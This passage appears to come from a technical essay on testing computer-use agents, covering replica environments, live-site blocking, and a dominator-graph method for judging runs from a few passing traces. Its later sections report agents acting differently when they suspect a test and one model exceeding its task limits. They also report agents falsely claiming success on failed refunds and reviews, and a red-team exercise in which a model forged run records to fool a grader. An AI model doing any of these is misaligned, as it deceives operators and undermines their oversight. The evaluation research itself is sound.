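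UI-TARS was the only agent in the table that worked from screenshots alone. Its trouble with the dark theme depended on screen size. In a separate comparison at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, it completed 6% of tasks in the dark theme and 69% in the default. At 1,280 by 720 pixels, the figures were 61% and 63%. A tester who had tried only the larger screen would have concluded that UI-TARS can't read dark pages. The other agents also received a text description of the page, which stays the same when the colors change. On one set of simple tasks, GPT-4o completed all of them with that description and 11% without it.

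Large swings in success on a single task may be due to chance. Ullrich and colleagues list, for each agent, the task on which success varied most, often from 0% to 100%. With three runs per version, an agent with a 50% chance of success in all eight versions would have a 41% chance of scoring 0% in at least one version and 100% in at least one other. Picking the most variable of 15 tasks makes such a result even more likely.

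### A script that never looks at the screen

A drawback of perfect resets is that a script can complete tasks by replaying recorded clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) wrote such a script from a leading model's successful runs. On OSWorld, the script completed 71.1% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, the model it copied, completed 70.6%. On 96 tasks from MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks, the script completed 41.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro, the model it copied there, completed 32.7%.

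If a task always starts in the same state and the software always responds in the same way, a sequence of actions that worked once will work again. A script that replays successful sequences can therefore complete any task that the model completed at least once in k attempts, so its expected score equals the model's pass@k. If the model completes a task half the time, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and the script can then complete that task in every run.

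This means that a high score on a fixed test is weak evidence that an agent can respond to what is on the screen, though it doesn't prove that the models had memorized OSWorld. The retailer's list of open requests changes all day, so a script that always clicks on the third customer would soon refund the wrong person.

D'Oro and colleagues propose five principles for building replicas, which they call PRISM:

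- *Privileged verification*: the checker reads the application's internal data.
- *Realistic environments*: the application looks and works like a real one.
- *Integrity-checked configurations*: software confirms that each version of a task is possible, consistent with the data, and not already complete.
- *Sandboxed execution*: the application needs no outside services and can return to any chosen state.
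- *Multifactorial variability*: several features of the test vary independently.

None of the ten existing test sets that they rated satisfied all five. OSWorld, for example, has fixed tasks and no systematic variation.

Their own test set, DigiWorld, contains 15 Android apps and 387 kinds of task. Varying the task details (such as the amount and recipient of a payment), the data already in the app, the visual theme and the starting screen gives more than 3.2 million valid configurations. The integrity check removes invalid cases, such as a payment larger than the account balance or a task that would count as complete before the agent acts. On a refund page, the second rule would catch a request that an earlier run had already paid.

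On DigiWorld, the blind script completed 6.9% of tasks, compared with 45.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks the script completed were mostly simple ones, such as opening the contact list, where the button never moves.

### Ten runs on one task or on ten

D'Oro and colleagues measured the effect of each feature by comparing configurations that differed only in that feature. Claude's success rate shifted by an average of 19 points when the details of the task changed, 17 when the data changed, 16 when the theme changed and 14 when the starting screen changed.

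Much of the measured shift between configurations may be chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of success and each configuration gets three runs, two identical configurations will differ by 31 points on average. In an appendix that assumes three runs, D'Oro and colleagues estimate that the true success rates for different configurations of the same task have a standard deviation of only about 5 points. Elsewhere they report 20 runs per configuration, so it is unclear how much of the shift is due to chance. Success rates vary much more between tasks in the same app, with a standard deviation of about 25 points.

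These estimates help a tester decide how to use ten runs. For an agent with an average success rate of 41%, the figure in their simulation, the standard error of the measured average would be about:

- 16 points for ten different tasks, run once each;
- 28 points for one task in ten configurations;
- 29 points for one task run ten times in one configuration.

D'Oro and colleagues advise drawing configurations at random instead of repeating a single one, and estimate that this takes 7,740 runs per model, or 20 for each kind of task. By their figures, though, a new task adds far more information than a new theme, so the retailer should use its ten runs for requests that differ in substance, such as a wrong item, a late delivery and a partial refund, before it tries the same request in dark mode. DigiWorld also can't show the effect of features it doesn't vary, such as a supervisor's note in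 a customer's record, which could matter more than any of the four it does vary.

The confidence interval also has to account for the choice of tasks. In simulations based on DigiWorld results, an interval that treated only the repeated runs as random contained the true success rate 17% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Allowing for the choice of configurations raised this to 56%, and allowing for the choice of tasks too raised it to 95%. The method, a *hierarchical bootstrap*, redraws tasks, configurations and runs from the results many times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average each time. The middle 95% of these averages forms the interval.

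### When the facts change during a run

On a live page, the refund policy may change after the agent reads it but before the agent approves the refund. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such changes in a simulated workplace.

In one task, the agent has to book a suitable clinic appointment. The booking site first shows where a session takes place, then silently changes the location in its records when the agent makes a later request. The agent can go back and check at any time. The researchers ran the same 16 bookings three times, changing only the confirmation page. One version showed nothing extra, another added a reminder with a link to the record, and the third added the reminder, the link and the current location.

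In the other task, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the limit on payments changes after it has read the policy. The correct amount is

min(claimed − deductible, current limit).

A $900 claim with a $100 deductible is worth $700 if the limit is $700, but only $500 if the limit has dropped to $500.

| Task and agent | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
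| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

Sixteen bookings are enough because the effect is large and each booking was tested under both conditions. Thirteen bookings succeeded with the location shown but failed with only the reminder, and none did the reverse. If showing the location made no difference, the chance of all 13 favoring the same condition would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002. This result stays significant after a correction for the 12 tests in the paper, but the gain for Sonnet 5, where eight claims favored one condition and none the other, is no longer significant.

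The retailer couldn't have predicted Opus 5's clinic result from the model's perfect score on insurance. Without the extra display, Opus 5 looked up the policy again in all ten insurance runs, and Sonnet 5 did so in one. In the clinic task, Opus 5 followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with a reminder. The difference may be because the insurance instructions mention the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions contain no such hint.

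The change occurred in every run being compared, so the experiment measures only the effect of the display. Showing the value also saved the agent some of its 48 permitted actions. The agents used a simplified browser interface that gave them text as well as screenshots. The researchers planned a screenshot-only version but abandoned it before any model ran because some pages didn't fit on the screen. Even so, the result suggests an easy precaution: the retailer could show the current policy terms beside the Approve button.

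### Certifying a test before using it

An agent that books the wrong clinic may have missed the change. But the location may also have changed before the agent first saw it, or the promised notice may never have reached the agent. Kadu and colleagues therefore certify each test before any model attempts it. They confirm that:

- the right record changes once, at the right moment, and nothing else changes;
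- the page shows what the record contains, and the agent receives it;
- a scripted agent can complete every generated version of the task;
- a deliberately careless scripted agent fails;
- the grader rejects damaged records of runs and accepts sound ones.

If one of these checks can't run, the test doesn't go ahead. After each run, the software first checks whether the run is valid and only then whether the agent succeeded, so an outage at the model's provider doesn't count against the agent. Separate code then recomputes the verdict from the saved evidence. The process uncovered 11 defects, seven of them in code that had already produced a verdict on a model's run.

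The researchers also tested their own grading software by altering saved records of runs so that the runs should no longer count, for example by moving the change of location to before the agent first saw it. In one challenge, GPT-6 designed the alterations from the written rules and the record format, without seeing the software. The software accepted all ten intact records, rejected 24 of the 26 altered ones, and gave no verdict on the other two.

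In a harder challenge, a Gemini agent both designed the alterations and wrote the program that made them. The grader caught 25 of the 39 altered records, accepted 12 as sound, and wrongly rejected 3 of 16 intact records. Simple checks of the raw logs caught 4 of the 39. Kadu and colleagues dispute the expected verdict in 19 cases. Because the records were made to deceive, these error rates don't predict how often the grader errs on ordinary runs. But a grader's measured accuracy does depend on who designs the challenge.

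### From the replica to the real page

Savadikar and colleagues copied three real shops, including the products, and had GPT-5 attempt each task three times on both the originals and the copies. It succeeded in 72.7% of runs on the originals and 72.4% on the copies, and took about 13 steps on each.

Individual runs agreed less well, with GPT-5 succeeding on one version and failing on the other in 26.8% of matched pairs. Some disagreement would occur even between two runs on the same shop, as it did when GPT-5 mini repeated ComponentBench. Without a figure for repeated runs on these shops, we can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to chance and how much to the copy.

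The copies also had shorter policy pages, which may have made a task that matters for refunds easier. GPT-5 found the answer in the returns policy in 44.4% of runs on the real shops and 66.7% on the copies. These percentages match 4 and 6 successes out of 9, so the difference may be chance. Still, a retailer that builds a replica should copy its policy word for word.

Could a replica make ten live runs more informative? Suppose the tester runs the same ten requests on both. If the ten happen to be difficult, they will also score below the replica's overall average, and the tester can adjust the live result upward. This multiplies the variance by

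1 − r²,

where r is the correlation between paired results. Savadikar and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 0.33, so ten live runs would be worth about 11. Running each request many times on the replica would help more. But even if every request were exactly as hard on the replica as on the live page, ten live runs would be worth only about 15.

A replica also contains only what its designers put into it. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) notes that simulations approximate hidden processes such as payments without carrying them out. A copied refund page may show "Refund approved" every time, although a real payment company sometimes declines the transfer. To be more realistic, *WebForge* (2026) includes pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. *TimeWarp* (2026) provides several versions of the same websites, so researchers don't have to wait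 for real sites to change.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 144 live websites instead of replicas. It sets 153 tasks, such as ordering goods or applying for a job, and blocks only the last step. A person first completed each task while software identified the request that would submit the order or form. When an agent later sent a matching request, the software saved its contents and blocked it from reaching the site.

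Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. Agents often reached the final confirmation page but didn't press the button. Sonnet 4.6 succeeds about 70% of the time on OSWorld, but the gap doesn't measure what replicas leave out, because the tasks are different. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) also notes that some failures on live sites come from the site's restrictions. Results on live sites also go out of date. In *EverydayBench* (November 2026), the best of 23 agent configurations passed 54.55% of 77 other tasks on the live web.

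The retailer could use the same blocking method on its own refund page. The agent would work on a real request in the live application, and software would stop the approval before it reached the server. The retailer could then use one unpaid $60 refund for ten runs. But any notes the agent saved would stay in the record, and the test couldn't show how the agent handles an error after approval.

### When the agent suspects a test

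An agent may behave differently on a replica because it can tell that the system isn't real. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looked after a simulated habitat, and in early trials they noticed placeholder names and sensor clocks that started at zero. After the researchers corrected such details, the word "simulation" or a variant of it appeared in only three reports over 672 runs. The agents may still have suspected a simulation without writing about it. A refund replica whose customers are all called "Test User" would offer similar clues.

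*SayDo* (2026) compared how agents controlling simulated robots behaved with and without such suspicions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other runs. Two other open models showed the same tendency. If it holds generally, tests on replicas will make agents look safer than they are. But suspicion may not have caused the caution, since an obviously dangerous request may both look like a test and lead a model to refuse. In one run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation where the correct response might be to refuse, but carried out the instruction anyway.

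Suspecting a test can also make an agent less careful. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), the model GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial test of its abilities, which led it to try methods outside the limits of its task.

Researchers usually detect suspicion by reading the agent's reasoning. *Trilemma* (2026) uses AI judges that see only this reasoning. The judges distinguish remarks about how the environment works, such as a clock that moves too slowly, from remarks that the people in it aren't real. A rented agent's reasoning isn't always available. In *SayDo*, the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely for firm conclusions.

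The retailer could instead run the same requests on two versions of its replica, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic names, dates and order histories, and count how often the agent opens the policy before approving a refund. If the counts differ, the signs of a test affect the agent. If they don't, the agent may have recognized both versions as tests. Detecting a ten-point drop takes hundreds of runs, as calculated earlier, but the retailer can do them on a replica without paying out real refunds.

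## Learning the required steps from two to ten passing runs

L* may need thousands of queries, which nobody can make on a production interface, so Sharma and colleagues work only from existing runs. Their method uses two to ten traces of correct runs to identify the screens that every correct run must reach, which they call *essential states*. It then checks each new run for these states and ignores any other screens.

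An earlier system, *LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), judged runs in a similar way but relied on people to choose the screens. Annotators marked the essential states of 496 phone tasks. One task was to open Microsoft Excel, installing it if necessary, and go to the login page. The annotators marked the open app and the login page as essential, but not the installation. The system's verdicts matched those of human judges nearly 80% of the time. Sharma and colleagues replace the annotators with an algorithm.

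### From three runs to one graph

Suppose the retailer has three correct refund runs. "Requests" is the list of open requests, "Search" is a page of search results, and "Approved" is the confirmation of the $60 refund.

| Run | Screens in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Requests → Record → Loading → Policy → Approved |
| 2 | Requests → Record → Policy → Approved |
| 3 | Requests → Search → Record → Loading → Policy → Approved |

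The method first turns the traces into a *prefix tree acceptor*, a graph in which each screen is a node and each action is an arrow to the next screen. A single run forms a line, and several runs form a tree that branches wherever runs first differ. Runs 1 and 2 share Requests and Record before separating, while run 3 splits from them after Requests. The tree has 12 nodes for the 15 screenshots, including three copies of Policy and three of Approved.

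A tree can't show that a screen is optional, because its branches never rejoin. On run 1's branch, the only way to reach that copy of Approved is through Loading. The method therefore merges nodes that show the same screen, so that different routes can meet again. This reduces the 12 nodes to six, with seven arrows:

- Requests → Record and Requests → Search
- Search → Record
- Record → Loading and Record → Policy
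- Loading → Policy
- Policy → Approved

### Finding the screens that no path avoids

In a graph with a starting node s, a node d *dominates* a node v if every path from s to v passes through d, so every node dominates itself. The idea dates from 1959, and compilers use it to work out which parts of a program must run before others. In the refund graph, Record dominates Policy. Loading doesn't, because another arrow goes straight from Record to Policy.

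A simple rule gives all the dominators. Write Dom(v) for the set of nodes that dominate v. Then

Dom(s) = {s}, and Dom(v) = {v} ∪ ⋂ Dom(p),

where the intersection covers every node p with an arrow to v. In other words, a screen's dominators are the screen itself and whatever dominates all the screens that lead to it.

| Screen | Screens that lead to it | Dominators |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | none | Requests |
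| Search | Requests | Requests, Search |
| Record | Requests, Search | Requests, Record |
| Loading | Record | Requests, Record, Loading |
| Policy | Record, Loading | Requests, Record, Policy |
| Approved | Policy | Requests, Record, Policy, Approved |

To find Policy's dominators, for example, we compare those of Record (Requests and Record) with those of Loading (Requests, Record and Loading). Both sets contain Requests and Record, and adding Policy itself completes the row. One pass through the table is enough here because the graph has no loops. In a graph with loops, a program starts by assuming that every node dominates every other node except the start, then applies the rule repeatedly until the sets stop changing.

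The *immediate dominator* of a node is its closest dominator other than itself. The algorithm starts at the last screen and moves from each node to its immediate dominator until it reaches the start. Here it visits Approved, Policy, Record and Requests. In reverse order, these are the essential states, which don't include Search or Loading.

If correct runs can end in different ways, such as an approved refund or a referral to a supervisor, the algorithm traces a chain back from each ending and joins the chains into a tree. A tester should then compare a new run with only one chain. Sharma and colleagues describe the method this way in their text, but their printed algorithm lists the states of the whole tree, so a run would have to pass through the steps for both endings.

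For these three runs, keeping only the screens that appear in every run would give the same four essential states. The two methods can give different results because a merged graph may contain paths that no run took. If a fourth correct run opened the policy before the record, the graph would gain the path Requests → Record → Approved. Policy would then no longer be essential in the graph, even though all four runs visited it.

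### Checking a new run

A new run passes if the essential states appear in it in the right order, with any number of other screens between them. Sharma and colleagues call this *topological subsequence matching*. They measure the result as

coverage = (essential states matched ÷ all essential states) × 100%.

A run passes only if its coverage is at or above a threshold, typically 100%, and its last screen matches the model's last screen. The tester should therefore stop recording every run at the same point.

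Suppose the agent now handles two more requests:

- Requests → Record → Survey pop-up → Policy → Loading → Approved
- Requests → Record → Loading → Approved

The run with the pop-up contains all four essential states in order. Its coverage is 100% and it ends on the right screen, so it passes, although no earlier run contained a pop-up or had a loading screen after the policy. The other run never opens the policy, so it matches only three of the four states. Its coverage is 75% and it fails. It would have passed with a threshold of 75%, because coverage gives every essential state the same weight.

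Unlike this calculation, the printed algorithm leaves the last screen out of the list and checks it separately. This gives the failed run a coverage of two out of three, or 67%, but doesn't change the verdict.

A program can find the best match with a standard method for comparing sequences. Let M(i, j) be the largest number of the first i essential states that can be matched, in order, with the first j screens of the run. It is zero when i or j is zero. If essential state i and screen j are the same,

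M(i, j) = M(i − 1, j − 1) + 1.

Otherwise, M(i, j) is the larger of M(i − 1, j) and M(i, j − 1). This rule finds Approved in the failed run even though Policy is missing, so the checker can report which state it didn't find. It also detects steps in the wrong order. A run that goes Requests → Record → Approved → Policy contains all four states, but at most three in the right order.

### Deciding whether two screens are the same

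The calculations above assume that the software can recognize the policy page whenever it appears. GitHub calls this the hardest problem in validating agents, and the method handles it in three stages.

The method first compares screenshots using three quick image measures. A *perceptual hash* reduces each screenshot to a short code, and similar images have similar codes. The *structural similarity index*, or SSIM, compares patterns of light and dark. The third measure is the share of pixels that changed. The method merges the screens if all three measures clearly indicate a match, based on thresholds the tester sets in advance.

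If the measures are inconclusive, a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, compares the two screenshots side by side. Sharma and colleagues give GPT-5.1 as an example. They prompt the model to judge whether the differences are meaningful. The prompt lists window decorations, small font differences and changed timestamps as harmless, and different error messages, data or controls as meaningful. The model returns a verdict, an explanation and a confidence level.

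Finally, the method builds the graph, merging two screens only if the model classifies them as definitely equivalent. Otherwise, it keeps them as separate branches.

Merging too freely hides errors. If the comparison treats confirmations of $60 and $600 as the same screen, a wrong refund passes. Identical loading screens at different points in correct runs can cause a less obvious problem. Suppose one run has a loading screen before the policy and another has one after it. If the method merges the two, the graph gains the path Requests → Record → Loading → Approved. The failed run above took this path, but the graph now treats it as a possible correct run, so Policy is no longer essential. A tester can prevent this by merging loading screens only when they come at the same point in the task.

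Merging too little can also hide errors. Suppose the policy page has a holiday banner in run 2, and the method treats it as a different page. The graph then contains two policy pages, and each correct run visits only one of them. The method treats neither as essential, so a later run can skip the policy and still pass. But if the method makes the same mistake while checking a new run, the result is a false fail, because it doesn't recognize the policy page that the agent opened.

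The prompt treats different data as meaningful, which would cause trouble for the retailer. It can't refund the same customer three times, so its three runs will show different names and order numbers. A model that follows the prompt literally would treat the three records as different, and Record would not be essential. The retailer would have to tell the model to ignore differences between customers but not an amount that doesn't match the order. On a replica, the retailer could use the same customer each time.

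### How well software compares screens

No threshold for the image measures is likely to work everywhere. Yandrapally, Stocco and Mesbah (2020), in *Near-Duplicate Detection in Web App Model Inference*, tested ten ways of comparing web pages, including a perceptual hash and SSIM. They used labeled pairs of pages from real websites to choose the best thresholds, then tried the methods on nine other web applications. None could find all the near-duplicates without also merging pages that did different things. The F1 score of one method, which compares the structure of the pages' code, fell from 0.95 to 0.45 as unrecognized duplicates accumulated in the model. Fewer such errors can accumulate in a graph built from ten short runs, but each one can remove an essential state.

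Training on labeled examples helps a model recognize near-duplicate pages. In *Neural Embeddings for Web Testing*, Kanaththage, Starace and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reached an F1 score of 96%. But their model takes a page's code as input instead of a screenshot, and they trained it on a large set of labeled pairs, which a retailer with ten traces doesn't have.

Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixel Diffs*, measured both kinds of error. They made single changes to web pages and labeled each one meaningful (such as a new price or a missing button) or harmless (such as a slight shift in position).

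| Method | Harmless changes ignored | Meaningful changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | 0% | 100% |
| Pixel comparison with some tolerance | 6.7% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, untrained for the task | 21.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, untrained for the task | 99.6% | 65.7% |
| Four systems trained for the task | 86–97% | 94–96% |

Qwen would merge too much and Llama too little. Both are small, old models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. They still show that a tester has to measure both kinds of error, since a model that always answers "no change" would correctly ignore every harmless change.

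Larger models rarely report differences that don't exist, but they often overlook real ones. In *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 13 models looked for a single small change between two versions of a web page. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each reported a difference in only 0.4% of identical pairs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found the most changes, identified only 40.7% of them. Many of the changes in the test, such as slightly rounder corners, are ones a refund checker should ignore anyway. Changed text matters more for refunds, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best there, finding 70.3% of the changes. A checker that missed three text changes in ten could easily accept $600 in place of $60. The retailer would do better to extract the amount from the page and compare it exactly. LlamaTouch made this kind of check possible by letting annotators mark parts of a screen, such as a text box, that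 had to match.

Showing the model more than two screenshots also seems to help. *ViBR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 463 pairs of phone screens to determine whether an action recorded on one could still be carried out on the other. SSIM scored an F1 of 0.62, as did GPT-4o when it saw only the two screens. When GPT-4o also saw what had happened after the recorded action, its score rose to 0.72. Marking the part of the screen where the action took place raised it to 0.87. That final score is less impressive than it looks, because 352 of the pairs were matches, and always answering "match" would score 0.86 if matches count as the positive class. The gain from extra context is still useful to the retailer, because its traces already contain the next screen and the agent's action.

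In the worst case, the method compares every screen with every screen from the other runs, which means 3,645 comparisons for ten runs of nine screens. Each of Feng and colleagues' comparisons took GPT-4o about four seconds and cost half a cent, so sending all 3,645 to the model would take about four hours and cost $18. The image measures decide the easy cases without the model, which considerably reduces the time and cost. Checking a new run takes far fewer comparisons, because the method only looks for the essential states.

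Comparing screenshots can't detect a difference that isn't on the screen. In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps to test models that predict what an app will do next. In each pair, the visible screen and the next action were identical, but the results differed because of something hidden, such as the clipboard's contents or a file's location. They repeated 25 of the pairs three times, and all 150 runs had the expected result. Earlier screens sometimes reveal such a difference, but when they don't, the checker needs other evidence, such as the payment company's record of a refund.

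### Keeping the required steps or the whole machine

Older methods also begin with a prefix tree and merge its nodes, but they keep the whole machine. *k-tails*, a classic example, merges two nodes if the k steps after them are the same. *Automatic Mining of Specifications from Invocation Traces and Method Invariants* (Krka, Brun and Medvidovic, 2014) explains that k is hard to choose because a small k causes false merges, while a large k causes so few merges that the machine accepts little beyond the runs it has already seen. In one of the paper's examples, k-tails with k = 2 merged nodes from two runs of a program that stores items in a stack. One stack had room for an item and the other had none, so the resulting machine allowed a stack to lose its capacity halfway through a run.

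These machines can become very large. In *Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality* (2022), 41 machines built with k = 2 had 258 states on average, and the largest had 907. With k = 6, the average was about 1,272 and the largest had 9,637. Few people could work out what a correct run requires by reading a machine that large.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds much smaller machines by merging all the nodes that follow the same kind of action. The number of states is the number of kinds of action plus one. For 12 collections of agent traces, this gave 7 to 43 states, with 27 for OSWorld. Merging also makes the machine accept sequences that no run contained, but it still rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled sequences in the collections where this was tested.

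The six-screen refund graph is a small machine of this kind. Used as a strict checker, it would catch a second approval because no arrow leaves Approved. The list of essential states can miss that error. But the graph would also fail the correct run with the survey pop-up.

A whole machine needs more runs because it has to include every acceptable step, however rare. Cho and colleagues calculate that

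N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

runs are enough to see all r transitions with probability 1 − δ, if each appears in a run with probability at least p. For one set of coding-agent traces with 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 693 runs. The method of Sharma and colleagues doesn't need to see every rare detour, because it allows extra screens anywhere. It needs only enough variety to show which screens a correct run can do without.

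Cho and colleagues learn from failed as well as successful runs. They also use their machines for a different purpose, to predict an agent's next step and identify runs that are likely to fail. A tester can use the same graph for both purposes by extracting the essential states for a verdict and keeping the rest to look for unusual behavior.

### Set-up costs and explanations

Sharma and colleagues argue that their method takes little work to set up, because nobody has to write an assertion for every screen or collect the thousands of examples that a neural network would need to learn to tell passing runs from failing ones. The retailer could start with three genuine refund requests, which it would have had to pay anyway. At the price of GPT-6 Astra on low effort, the three runs would cost about $1.60, not counting the employee's time checking them.

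They also argue that people can understand the verdicts. In GitHub's example of a failed search in a code editor, the checker reports that the "Search Results" state was never reached after "Search Dialog", so a developer can go straight to that part of the trace. The learned model is just as easy to inspect. An employee can read the refund task's four essential states in a few seconds and would notice if Policy were missing.

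An explanation such as "Policy missing" may mean either that the agent skipped the page or that the comparison failed to recognize it, and someone has to look at the screenshots to find out which. GitHub contrasts the method with asking one opaque model to judge another. That is fair insofar as the model compares only pairs of screens, not the whole run, and gives a reason each time. But in unclear cases, the verdict still depends on the model's answer.

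Sharma and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- *Passing runs.* The method can't learn from failures alone, so someone has to supply at least a few correct runs.
- *Dependence on a model.* Unclear comparisons require a multimodal model, which adds cost and delay. The image measures can work without it, but less reliably.
- *Visible states.* The current version relies on screenshots. Software without a screen would need another record of its state, such as database entries.
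- *Timing.* The method checks the order of screens but not how long they last, so it treats a loading screen that lasts an hour like one that lasts a second.

They propose adding time limits, learning from failed runs, and combining screenshots with page code and network traffic. They also suggest updating the model automatically with each new passing run. This would remove optional screens that happened to appear in all the original runs, but it could also make a checker's mistake permanent. If a run that skipped the policy passed by mistake, the update would add an arrow from Record to Approved. Policy would no longer be an essential state, so every later run that skipped it would pass too.

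## How well the learned model has been tested, and where it can err

Sharma and colleagues tested their method on 25 runs, and it classified all of them correctly. But the runs came from one application with one planted fault. Calculations on the refund task also show how the method could reject correct runs or accept wrong ones.

### The VS Code case study

Sharma and colleagues wrote an extension for the code editor VS Code and set up two virtual machines, one with the extension installed and another without it to imitate a product bug. They learned a model from three correct runs and used it to judge 25 others: 11 correct runs, 11 with the product bug, and 3 in which the agent had made a mistake.

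The table shows how low the method's true accuracy could still be. The one-sided limit uses the formula given earlier for runs that all pass. The two-sided limit is the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval and is slightly lower.

| Runs | Judged correctly | Two-sided lower limit | One-sided lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 of 25 | 86% | 89% |
| Correct runs | 11 of 11 | 72% | 76% |
| Product bug | 11 of 11 | 72% | 76% |
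| Agent error | 3 of 3 | 29% | 37% |

Both limits assume independent runs, but all 11 runs with a product bug have the same one, a missing extension. A checker that detects it once will probably detect it every time, so these runs are closer to one example of a bug than to eleven. A single success gives a one-sided limit of only 5%. A missing extension is also fairly easy to detect, because the screens it should produce can't appear. An extension that opened the right window with one wrong number in it would be a harder test. The faulty runs also came from a different machine, so any other visible difference between the two machines could have helped the checker.

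The method was less successful at explaining failures. It identified the cause in 8 of the 11 runs with the product bug and 1 of the 3 with an agent error, or 9 of 14 overall. Answering "product bug" every time would have been right in 11 of 14. Sharma and colleagues also report an F1 score of 52.2% for recognizing agent errors, which doesn't match their counts, because a method that finds one of three agent errors can score at most 50%, even with no false alarms. The figure may instead be an average of the F1 scores for the two causes, which would be 52.4% if the method blamed one or the other in every failed run.

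They compared the method with the agent's own reports of success or failure:

| Measure | Agent's own report | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.2% | 100% |
| Precision | 83.3% | 100% |
| Recall | 60.0% | 100% |

The agent's scores can't come from these 25 runs alone. An accuracy of 82.2% would mean 20.55 correct reports, and a recall of 60% would mean 6.6 of the 11 correct runs or 8.4 of the 14 failed ones. Elsewhere, the paper lists only two wrong reports, a claim of success on a failed run and a claim of failure on a correct one, which would give an accuracy of 23 out of 25, or 92%. The smallest set of runs that fits all three percentages has 73 runs. The percentages may instead be averages over repeated trials or several categories, but the paper doesn't explain them. The advantage over the agent's own report could therefore be 18 percentage points or only 8.

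Sharma and colleagues call the test a "controlled synthetic benchmark" and leave a large study to future work. GitHub says the same percentages come from "a real-world scenario" and calls them definitive. The paper's description is more accurate, because the researchers built the extension and created the bug by leaving it out.

The study also doesn't compare its method with simpler ones. A checker that looked only at the last screen might have caught the missing extension just as often, and so might one that looked for the screens all three training runs had in common. Without those comparisons, we can't tell whether finding dominators contributed to the perfect score.

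### What an agent's own report is worth

Other studies confirm that agents often report success after failing. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent built on the model Qwen3.7-Plus through 361 OSWorld tasks. The agent failed 71 of them, claimed success in 64 of those failures, and never declared that it had failed. In one run, it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" in its reasoning, then reported that the task was done.

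The agent's claims of success were right 80.7% of the time, but it completed 80.3% of all tasks, so a claim of success was almost no help in judging whether a particular run had succeeded. Of the 30 runs that ended without such a claim, 23 (77%) had succeeded. With UI-TARS-1.5, a much weaker agent, claims were right 44.9% of the time, compared with an overall success rate of 32.1%.

False reports are common in customer service too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 conversations in which agents handled requests through software tools. In one, an airline's agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. False claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This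 difference suggests that checks discourage or expose false claims, but the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

The rate of false claims ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In a second set of tasks, agents using older models claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs that had an explicit status report. Advani left out runs with no report and agent designs that always report success, so this figure doesn't describe all failures.

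More recent models still misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. A file counted as reviewed if the agent had seen even one line unique to it, but the agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, they claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 left 61 of its 100 reviews incomplete, falsely claimed a full review in 36 and admitted the gap in the other 25. GPT-5.6 Sol left 59 incomplete and admitted it in 3.

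These were coding agents, but a refund agent could likewise falsely report that it had read the policy. A trace is much better evidence than the agent's report, because it shows whether the policy page was ever open. Being more accurate than that report is therefore a low standard for a checker that can read the trace.

A trace can't prove that the refund went through. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered websites so that some showed a success message although the server had saved nothing. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return, received a forged confirmation and declared the task finished without checking the order. About 70% of the runs with this kind of alteration failed. If the refund page showed a false "Approved" screen, the trace would contain all four essential states, and the dominator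 method would pass the run.

### When an optional screen becomes a requirement

With few training runs, an optional screen may appear in all of them by chance, and the dominator method will then treat it as required. Sharma and colleagues don't estimate how often this would happen, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate.

Suppose an optional screen appears in a share p of correct runs. The chance that it appears in all n training runs is pⁿ. A new correct run lacks the screen with probability 1 − p, so the chance that this screen causes a false fail is

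pⁿ(1 − p).

A survey that pops up in 90% of correct runs has a 73% chance of appearing in all three training runs. It then causes a false fail in one new run out of ten, which makes the overall risk 7.3%. If there are m such screens and they appear independently, the chance that at least one of them causes a false fail is

1 − [1 − pⁿ(1 − p)]ᵐ.

For ten screens, this gives:

| Each screen appears in | 3 training runs | 10 training runs | 30 training runs |
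|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of correct runs | 48% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
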